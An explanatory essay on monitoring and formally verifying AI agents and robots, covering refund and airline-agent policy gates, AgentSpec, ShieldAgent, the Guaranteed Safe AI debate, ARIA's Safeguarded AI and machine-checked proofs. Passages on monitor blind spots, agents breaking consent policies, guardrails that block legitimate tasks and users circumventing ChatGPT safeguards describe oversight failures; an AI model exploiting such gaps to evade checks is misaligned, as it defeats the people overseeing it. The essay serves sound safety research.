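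A record can also be true but too old. An approval for last week's refund should not count for today's. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested a monitor that tracks the order of events alongside one that reads the text of a report. On its own, the text monitor missed absent and outdated approvals, while the event-order monitor missed a miscategorized report. The test used scripted sequences and one monitor of each kind, so it illustrates the need for both but gives no general error rate.

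### Conditions that a model has to judge

Consent is harder to read from a database. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes". If a customer says "yes" to a list of three changes, it is unclear whether that covers all three. Yu and colleagues scored the same conversations under both readings. When each change needed its own "yes", 66.3% of the unprotected agent's changes broke the policy. When one "yes" could cover the whole list, 36.8% did. With their gate, the rate was 2.6% under either reading.

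To audit the handwritten rules, Yu and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge a sample of 160 changes. Its judgments differed from the rules' results on 77. In 30 of them, the transcript showed that the model had got a plain fact wrong. For example, it judged that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. Another 43 disagreements were about what counts as confirmation, and three came from mistakes in the rules. The sample deliberately included many suspected violations, so these numbers don't give the model's general error rate, and newer models may do better. Even so, simple code can check a deadline, so there is little reason to have a model judge it.

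In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use a language model only to label which events have occurred, much as GPT-4o labelled the traffic-light pictures, and use temporal logic to track the order of events. Their example rules include both kinds of condition. One forbids transactions above $10,000 without human authorisation, and another requires the agent to "warmly greet" the customer.

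With this division of work, small labelling models matched or beat much larger models that judged the whole record themselves. Models tracked the order of events less accurately as the events grew further apart and the number of rules increased. Temporal logic removes this source of error, but it can't correct a wrong label for "warmly". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) also checks the order of events, and its rules can refer directly to the current state of a tool, so those conditions don't need labelling.

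In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) measured the errors of a system that relies heavily on judgement. The system extracts temporal-logic rules from policy documents. For each action, models search the history, answer yes-or-no questions and call content-moderation services to decide which propositions are true. A conventional program then checks the rules. The system identified 90.1% of the violated rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe cases. GPT-4o, given the whole policy in a single prompt, identified only 31.5% of the violated rules.

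Suppose the refund agent's consent check had the same error rates, and the agent proposed 1,000 refunds a day, 20 of them without the customer's agreement. The check would stop 18 of those 20, let two through and wrongly block about 47 of the others. The company could send all 65 blocked refunds to an employee, but the two that got through would look like any other refund.

Chen and colleagues also weight the rules, because some extracted rules may be wrong and treating every rule as absolute can cause many false alarms. The final decision is therefore a weighted judgement, even though a formal program has checked each rule.

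### Lists and thresholds as stand-ins

Designers can avoid some judgements by replacing a vague condition with one that a program can read. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for such rules, each with a trigger, conditions and a response. To prevent water damage, for instance, the program checks a list of things that are allowed to get wet before a simulated household robot pours anything. The list includes houseplants but not laptops, so the program never has to decide what counts as harm.

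With handwritten rules, the robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories. Without them, it completed as many as 79% in one category. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules. The rules were based on detailed descriptions of the risks in the test, which weakens the perfect score as evidence. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, 95.6% of the cases those rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. In a separate test on computer code, handwritten rules flagged 333 programs, and Wang and colleagues judged 58 of them, or 17%, to be harmless.

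The list ignores circumstances. It allows the robot to water a houseplant that stands on a power strip, and it stops the robot from emptying a mug into an unlisted sink. A real robot must also recognise the houseplant, and its cameras and classifiers can make errors. Such errors can also affect the method in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), which uses temporal-logic rules about the actions a robot can take in its current environment. A program can check a written plan against these rules exactly, but the robot's information about its surroundings may be wrong.

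Conditions that stand in for a user's wishes can also block legitimate tasks. Yu and colleagues tested rules that let an agent write only to people, places or files that the user had named. In tests without an attacker, success fell from 75% to 70% on travel tasks, but from 90.5% to 14.3% on workplace messaging, where tasks often involve people and links that the agent finds along the way. Another condition looked for verbs such as "update" and "pay" in the user's messages, so it refused a request to "add an event".

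### Whether a specification of harm must be incomplete

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification can fully capture a concept like harm. Let O be the truth about whether an action is harmful, and let S be the specification. H(O) is the uncertainty about O in bits, and I(O; S) is the amount of that uncertainty which the specification removes. Young's theorem is

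I(O; S) < H(O)

for any external concept that is ambiguous or depends on context. The difference between the two sides is H(O | S), the same kind of remaining uncertainty as in Fano's inequality.

The theorem works only if "external" means that harm depends on something the specification leaves out. Uncertainty about O is not enough, because whether a refund exceeds $200 also varies from case to case, yet comparing two numbers settles it. The premise is plausible. A message about a patient's medication may be proper when it goes to her doctor and harmful when it goes to her employer. A designer can add the recipient to the rule, but harm would still depend on whether the patient gave permission and what exactly she permitted.

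Each addition may reduce the remaining uncertainty, but the theorem doesn't measure how much is left. Under the theorem, a specification is incomplete whether it is wrong once in a million cases or half the time. Young proposes measuring the ratio I(O; S)/H(O), and suggests estimating H(O) from how often people disagree about difficult cases.

A rule can also be incomplete and still err in only one direction. An agent that can't send email outside the company will never leak private information that way, although it will also fail to send many harmless messages. This works for narrow harms with a safe default but not for harm in general, because refusing to act can be harmful too, as when an agent withholds a refund that a customer urgently needs.

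*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a different obstacle, a 2021 result that no procedure can always decide whether a sufficiently expressive system's next action will cause harm. Even if everyone agrees on what harm means, the difficulty of predicting consequences remains. The paper notes that similar worst-case results about verification don't make every restricted property hard to check. Whether two card numbers match is a restricted property.

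*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem to writing contracts. People rarely foresee every situation, so they sometimes sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate when they know more. The refund company could do the same by letting code decide the readable conditions, sending doubtful cases to an employee, and revising the rules as new cases appear. This works only if somebody notices the doubtful cases, including those that meet every readable condition.

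Young instead proposes hardware limits on a machine's speed, force and reach, which require no definition of harm. These quantities are measurable, and limiting them would prevent many injuries, though a slow, weak robot arm could still hand a patient the wrong medicine.

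## The dispute over provable safety in the physical world

Engineers like limits on a robot's speed and force partly because they can prove things about such limits. Since 2024, researchers have argued over how much such proofs can cover. Some want powerful AI systems to have mathematical guarantees about their effects on the world. Others think the guarantees will only ever apply to models of the world, in large part because of imperfect perception.

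### The sceptical argument, step by step

Reduced to its premises, the sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. A formal guarantee holds relative to a model of the world and the propositions in it.
2. A deployed system finds out whether those propositions are true only through perception.
3. Perception makes mistakes.
4. Therefore the guarantee does not bind the world.

Everyone in the dispute accepts that a guarantee holds only relative to a model. Guarantees about pedestrians depend on perception, which clearly makes mistakes, since a crossing with a hidden child can produce the same image as an empty one. Some other guarantees don't depend on perception. A vehicle whose motor and gears can't turn the wheels faster than 15 km/h keeps to that speed on level ground without a camera, and a check that compares a refund with $200 uses the number itself.

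The conclusion still doesn't follow. Let A be the event that all of a theorem's assumptions hold during a run, and V the event that the agent breaks its rule. If the theorem rules out V whenever A holds, then violations can happen only in runs where A fails, so

P(V) ≤ P(not A)

Suppose a theorem shows that the delivery vehicle obeys its rule as long as its brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², nobody runs faster than 3 m/s, and position estimates are never off by more than 2 metres. If at least one of these assumptions fails on 1 approach in 10,000, the vehicle breaks its rule on at most 1 approach in 10,000. That is a claim about real streets, and observations there could show it to be false. The theorem proves only that the vehicle breaks its rule no more often than the assumptions fail, so somebody has to measure how often they fail.

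The same inequality shows why the theorem that assumes perfect labels is of little use. For the classifier that produces ten labels a second, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of error, that assumption fails in about 97% of hours. The theorem then guarantees only that the chance of a violation in a given hour is at most about 97%, which is hardly better than no guarantee. The sceptics are therefore right about this theorem, but their argument doesn't apply to theorems whose assumptions usually hold.

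### World model, specification and verifier

The best-known proposal for such guarantees, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and others can check that certificate. For the delivery vehicle, the world model would include braking, how pedestrians move and the camera's errors.

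Dalrymple and colleagues do not require an absolute guarantee. They accept a proof that the system always obeys the specification, a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, or an estimate of that limit that converges on the correct value with more computing time. They also allow for doubt about the world model by letting the verifier use a set of models or a probability distribution over models. The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

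They argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The bridges are good evidence that a theory about a model can make real objects safer. But an engineer who is unsure about a load can add a safety margin by using thicker steel, and no similar margin protects a pedestrian whom the classifier has missed.

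The proposal's example for perception is a set of redundant sensors that are assumed to fail independently. Confirming that assumption takes nearly as much testing as validating the whole system would.

The more promising idea is over-approximation, in which the model allows everything that can actually happen and some things that can't. Let T(s) be the set of states that can actually follow state s, and M(s) the set that the model allows to follow it. The model is sound if T(s) lies inside M(s) for every s. Every real run is then also a run of the model, so if all the model's runs are safe, all real runs are too. The model doesn't have to predict what will happen. For example, a model in which pedestrians can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second covers a pedestrian who stands still or turns back halfway, but not one who runs faster than that.

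This works much less well for labels. If a classifier sometimes misses people, a sound model must allow the label "clear" when somebody is in the crossing. The verifier then has to reject a vehicle that enters on "clear", because some of its runs in the model are unsafe. If that label is the vehicle's only evidence, only policies that never enter an unseen crossing pass, which is sound but useless for deliveries. Designers can assign a probability to the misses, which again requires testing, or replace the label with measurements of empty space, as certified control does with lidar.

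### Two critics and a reply

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation, and reality, and says that each step from one to the next can go wrong. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but thinks many papers overclaim. He says that even a small modern network, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's tools to verify usefully. He also says of the world model that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather that person worked directly on what could go wrong.

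Moving a problem can be progress if the new version is easier. For example, it is much easier to test whether a vehicle's brakes deliver 5 m/s² on wet asphalt than whether the vehicle is safe. But the criticism is accurate for *ped*. Once everything else is in the model, the remaining problem is whether the classifier detects the people who are there, which was the original difficulty.

Andrew Dickson, the other critic, argues that proofs will apply only for short periods and only to simplified, uncertain representations of the world. He also objects that the detailed data a model needs about the starting state are often unavailable. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers verified that the software was free of certain internal faults, but had no proof that the lander would land, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the program.

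Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model must be sound and need not be complete. For example, it can correctly bound a temperature below 50 without the exact value or complete data about the starting state. She also rejects the choice between certainty and mere estimates, because a proof that an event has at most a 1% chance is a third option. She adds that other approaches to AI safety also rest on assumptions, and that this one makes them explicit.

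Her second line of defence is a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller when they differ. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and a monitor could detect when the real ball departs from this approximation. That is plausible for a ball, because a wrong prediction shows up within a fraction of a second. But when the perception system misses a pedestrian, the observation is an empty crossing, which is normal according to the model, so the monitor detects no mismatch until it is too late.

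Ammann describes a design with two controllers that lets the verifier look only a couple of steps ahead. An advanced controller drives as long as the system stays in states from which a simple backup controller can recover. For the delivery vehicle, the backup would be the brakes, and a state would be recoverable if the vehicle could still stop before the line. The verifier needs no information about pedestrians until the last point at which the vehicle can stop. Beyond that point the vehicle is safe only if the crossing is empty, so the guarantee again depends on a single label, or on other evidence that nobody is there.

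Short-range checking is also what engineers have managed to use in practice, at least for language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that runtime monitoring was the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and that its guarantees covered one or a few steps. In one of the studies, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task.

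Ammann thinks the approach is best suited to fields with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She concedes that it is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Safety at a pedestrian crossing depends on what individual people do, yet she also lists autonomous vehicles among the present or near-future applications. The two statements are compatible if the guarantee covers things like braking and following distance, and someone else is responsible for whether a child steps off the kerb.

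### The exchange about driverless cars

Manheim (2024) chose driverless cars to defend a narrower claim, in a post now titled *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. He did not argue that proofs could make AI safe in general, only that they can be useful for a physical system among people. His design has several layers:

- At the bottom is a verified operating-system kernel, which rules out certain software faults.
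- Ordinary reliability engineering supplies failure rates for the sensors.
- Above these sits Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the formal driving rules from Mobileye's 2017 paper. They define what a car must do to avoid causing an accident.
- A neural network may do the driving, but simple verified code blocks any action that breaks the rules.

The post originally stated that if everyone on the road followed the rules, such cars would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, called this an obvious falsehood. He wrote that accidents could also happen if the road was more slippery than the software estimated, if the software misread the layout of the road despite accurate sensors, or if an obstruction forced the car off the road for a few metres. He also wrote that RSS didn't mention pedestrians.

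Manheim was right that the paper discusses pedestrians. For example, it requires a car on a residential street to drive so that, if it reacts and brakes as required, it stays at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian. Habryka then read the paper and called its treatment of pedestrians extremely cursory, because it assumes that they follow rules too. In his view, the paper proves only that no accidents happen in "an extremely simplified toy world". Extending such a proof to real roads is the central difficulty for anyone who argues for provably safe AI, so a post that defends the idea has to address it.

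Manheim agreed that this step is extremely difficult, but answered that his claim was about not causing accidents, a weaker claim than having none. Habryka pointed out that the sentence used "have", not "cause". He doubted that either of them inherently cares about "responsibility", and he read the post as an attempt to prove certain outcomes impossible. A car could satisfy RSS and still drive recklessly among pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong.

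Manheim conceded that he should have written "cause" and corrected the sentence, adding exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, and meteors. But he kept his definition of safety. Any driver who goes anywhere risks hitting someone who leaps from behind an obstacle. He argued that if a system counted as safe only when no harm could occur around it, the only safe AI would be a dictator powerful enough to control every outcome. Another commenter asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city could have salted earlier.

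Habryka was right about the original sentence, and the correction changes what the theorem is about. "This car causes no accidents" depends on a definition of fault, and proving it would not rule out injuries in accidents where the car was not at fault. The crossing rule needs no definition of fault, because it only concerns whether the vehicle enters while someone is there. But under this rule, a pedestrian's bad behaviour no longer excuses the vehicle.

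A side discussion shows the role of perception most clearly. One commenter doubted that simple code could supervise a neural network, because either the code would restrict the car too much for it to drive well, or nobody could prove that the permitted actions were safe. Manheim answered that most of RSS consists of limits on speed and distance, and that right of way is also simple, provided the car recognises when those rules apply. Meeting that condition depends on the classifier's label. The code that uses the label may well be simple, but when Uber's and Waymo's cars went wrong, it is doubtful that their software had recognised what was in front of them.

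### Dietterich's objection

In a comment on the same post, Thomas Dietterich, the machine-learning researcher who holds that open-world safety can't be proved, called its method the standard one in safety engineering. Engineers traditionally combine the failure probabilities of parts such as brakes and engines, which works well for known hazards. Perception is harder because the system must report how uncertain it is, so that the controller can be careful at the right times.

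Dietterich considers uncertainty in familiar situations a solved problem. In unfamiliar situations, the system depends on novelty detection, which he believes no one can guarantee. Large vision models help in practice by covering more of the variety that people already know about. Predicting movement raises the same difficulty, because toddlers, deer and kangaroos each move differently and companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport. He concludes that safety in an open world can't be proved, because the proof "relies on perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification, which is impossible".

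The argument is strong against a system that has to recognise whatever it meets, but weaker against one that only has to recognise empty road. A vehicle that only drives into space it can show is clear doesn't need to identify the obstacles it stops for. It still has to assume a top speed for anything that might enter that space, and a new electric scooter could exceed the assumed speed. It also needs sensors that can't mistake an object for a gap. So Dietterich is right that no proof covers everything, but some of the remaining assumptions are much easier to test than "the system knows what it doesn't know".

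Manheim agreed with the general statement but denied that it affects the narrow one. He pointed out that code free of known technical weaknesses is still worth having, even though it doesn't stop a criminal from talking an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich then suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means roughly "apart from". Researchers would state their assumptions and measure progress by how far they could reduce them. Manheim liked the idea and renamed his post.

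Two assumptions are easy to compare when one implies the other. "Every label is right" implies "no pedestrian is ever missed", so a theorem that needs only the second is an improvement. Often, though, neither implies the other. One theorem might require that the camera misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and another that lidar never returns a false distant reading. Which assumption is smaller depends on how the two sensors behave, so people have to measure the sensors before they can compare the theorems.

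Dietterich also recommended the engineer Nancy Leveson's work, which treats safety as something an organisation must keep restoring after disturbances. He said the biggest threats are often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover. For example, a safety proof for the delivery vehicle that assumes clean lenses no longer applies if the company cuts the cleaning crew and the lenses get dirty, even though the code has not changed.

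### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme, was meant to take place partly in the physical world. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs the programme with £59 million. Dalrymple designed it, and its original aim was to show that advanced AI could run valuable, safety-critical systems behind a verified "gatekeeper".

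The plan has changed since then. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme had just cancelled its machine-learning strand because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme later dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. Existing projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to their scheduled end. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser.

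Ammann's programme thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives two reasons for the new direction: AI has advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither reason concerns perception, so the change is not an admission that the sceptics were right. Because of the change, though, the first demonstrations will come from a field where programs can read most of the relevant facts. Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall receives every bit of the data packets it has to judge.

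Work on physical systems, from grid control to robots that work around people, is still planned for later. The thesis cites an earlier American programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. That is good evidence that proofs about software hold on real machines, but the testers were attacking the software, and the proofs did not cover whether the helicopter's sensors were right. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over proving, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to check carefully. The current programme is due to end in late 2027 and has yet to decide whether to open another call for applications that year.

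### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal proofs have meanwhile become far easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines. A computer checks them, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

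EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports on proofs about small programs used to test libraries in a Google project, which runs software on random inputs to find crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these programs end normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and RISC-V processors.

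These guarantees depend on assumptions, but researchers are already reducing the number needed. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete program running on Linux on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Because the proof is about the finished machine code, it doesn't have to assume that the compiler that produced the code is free of bugs.

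These proofs don't depend on perception. The input is a string of bytes, the program receives exactly those bytes, and the processor model defines what counts as a crash. If a delivery vehicle used such a library to decode its camera images, a proof of this kind could show that no image file below the size limit will crash the decoder. It would not cover the classifier, which could still label a pedestrian in the image as a shadow.

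Even inside a computer, the specification can be wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for verified programming and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that when programs translate rules from plain language into logic, the results are usually well-formed but often change the rules' meaning, so a proof based on them can give false assurance. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing from a company that sells formal verification, also think that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and assumptions (*The proof is in the spec*). Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but finds that people mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified".

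### What cheaper proofs change for the vehicle

Suppose the delivery vehicle breaks its rule on 50 approaches in a million because of wrong labels, and on one more because of bugs in its code. A proof that rules out every bug would lower the total from 51 to 50, or about 2%. The same kind of proof would remove most of the risk for the rule that refunds must go to the card used for payment, because the main risk there is a programming mistake.

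The comparison looks better for the vehicle once attackers are involved. Someone who breaks into its computer could change the classifier's output from "occupied" to "clear", and a better classifier wouldn't prevent that. Verified software can block many of the ways an attacker could break in. It can also protect the small monitors that certified control depends on and the code that checks the sensors' signatures.

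Fast proofs also let designers change what the vehicle has to perceive. A perception contract needs a proof that the controller stays safe for every reading the contract allows, and engineers have to redo that proof whenever they change the controller. If each proof takes an hour rather than months, they can try hundreds of combinations of speed, sensor position and braking instead of settling for one contract, and keep the combination that tolerates the largest perception errors. The safety proof then needs a weaker assumption about perception, even with the same camera.

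Somebody still has to test whether the camera meets the assumption, and this work has not become easier in the same way. To show with 95% confidence that an assumption fails on fewer than 1 approach in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure, and a reliable record of who was in the crossing each time. Collecting those recordings may take months, even for a company that can prove a new theorem overnight.
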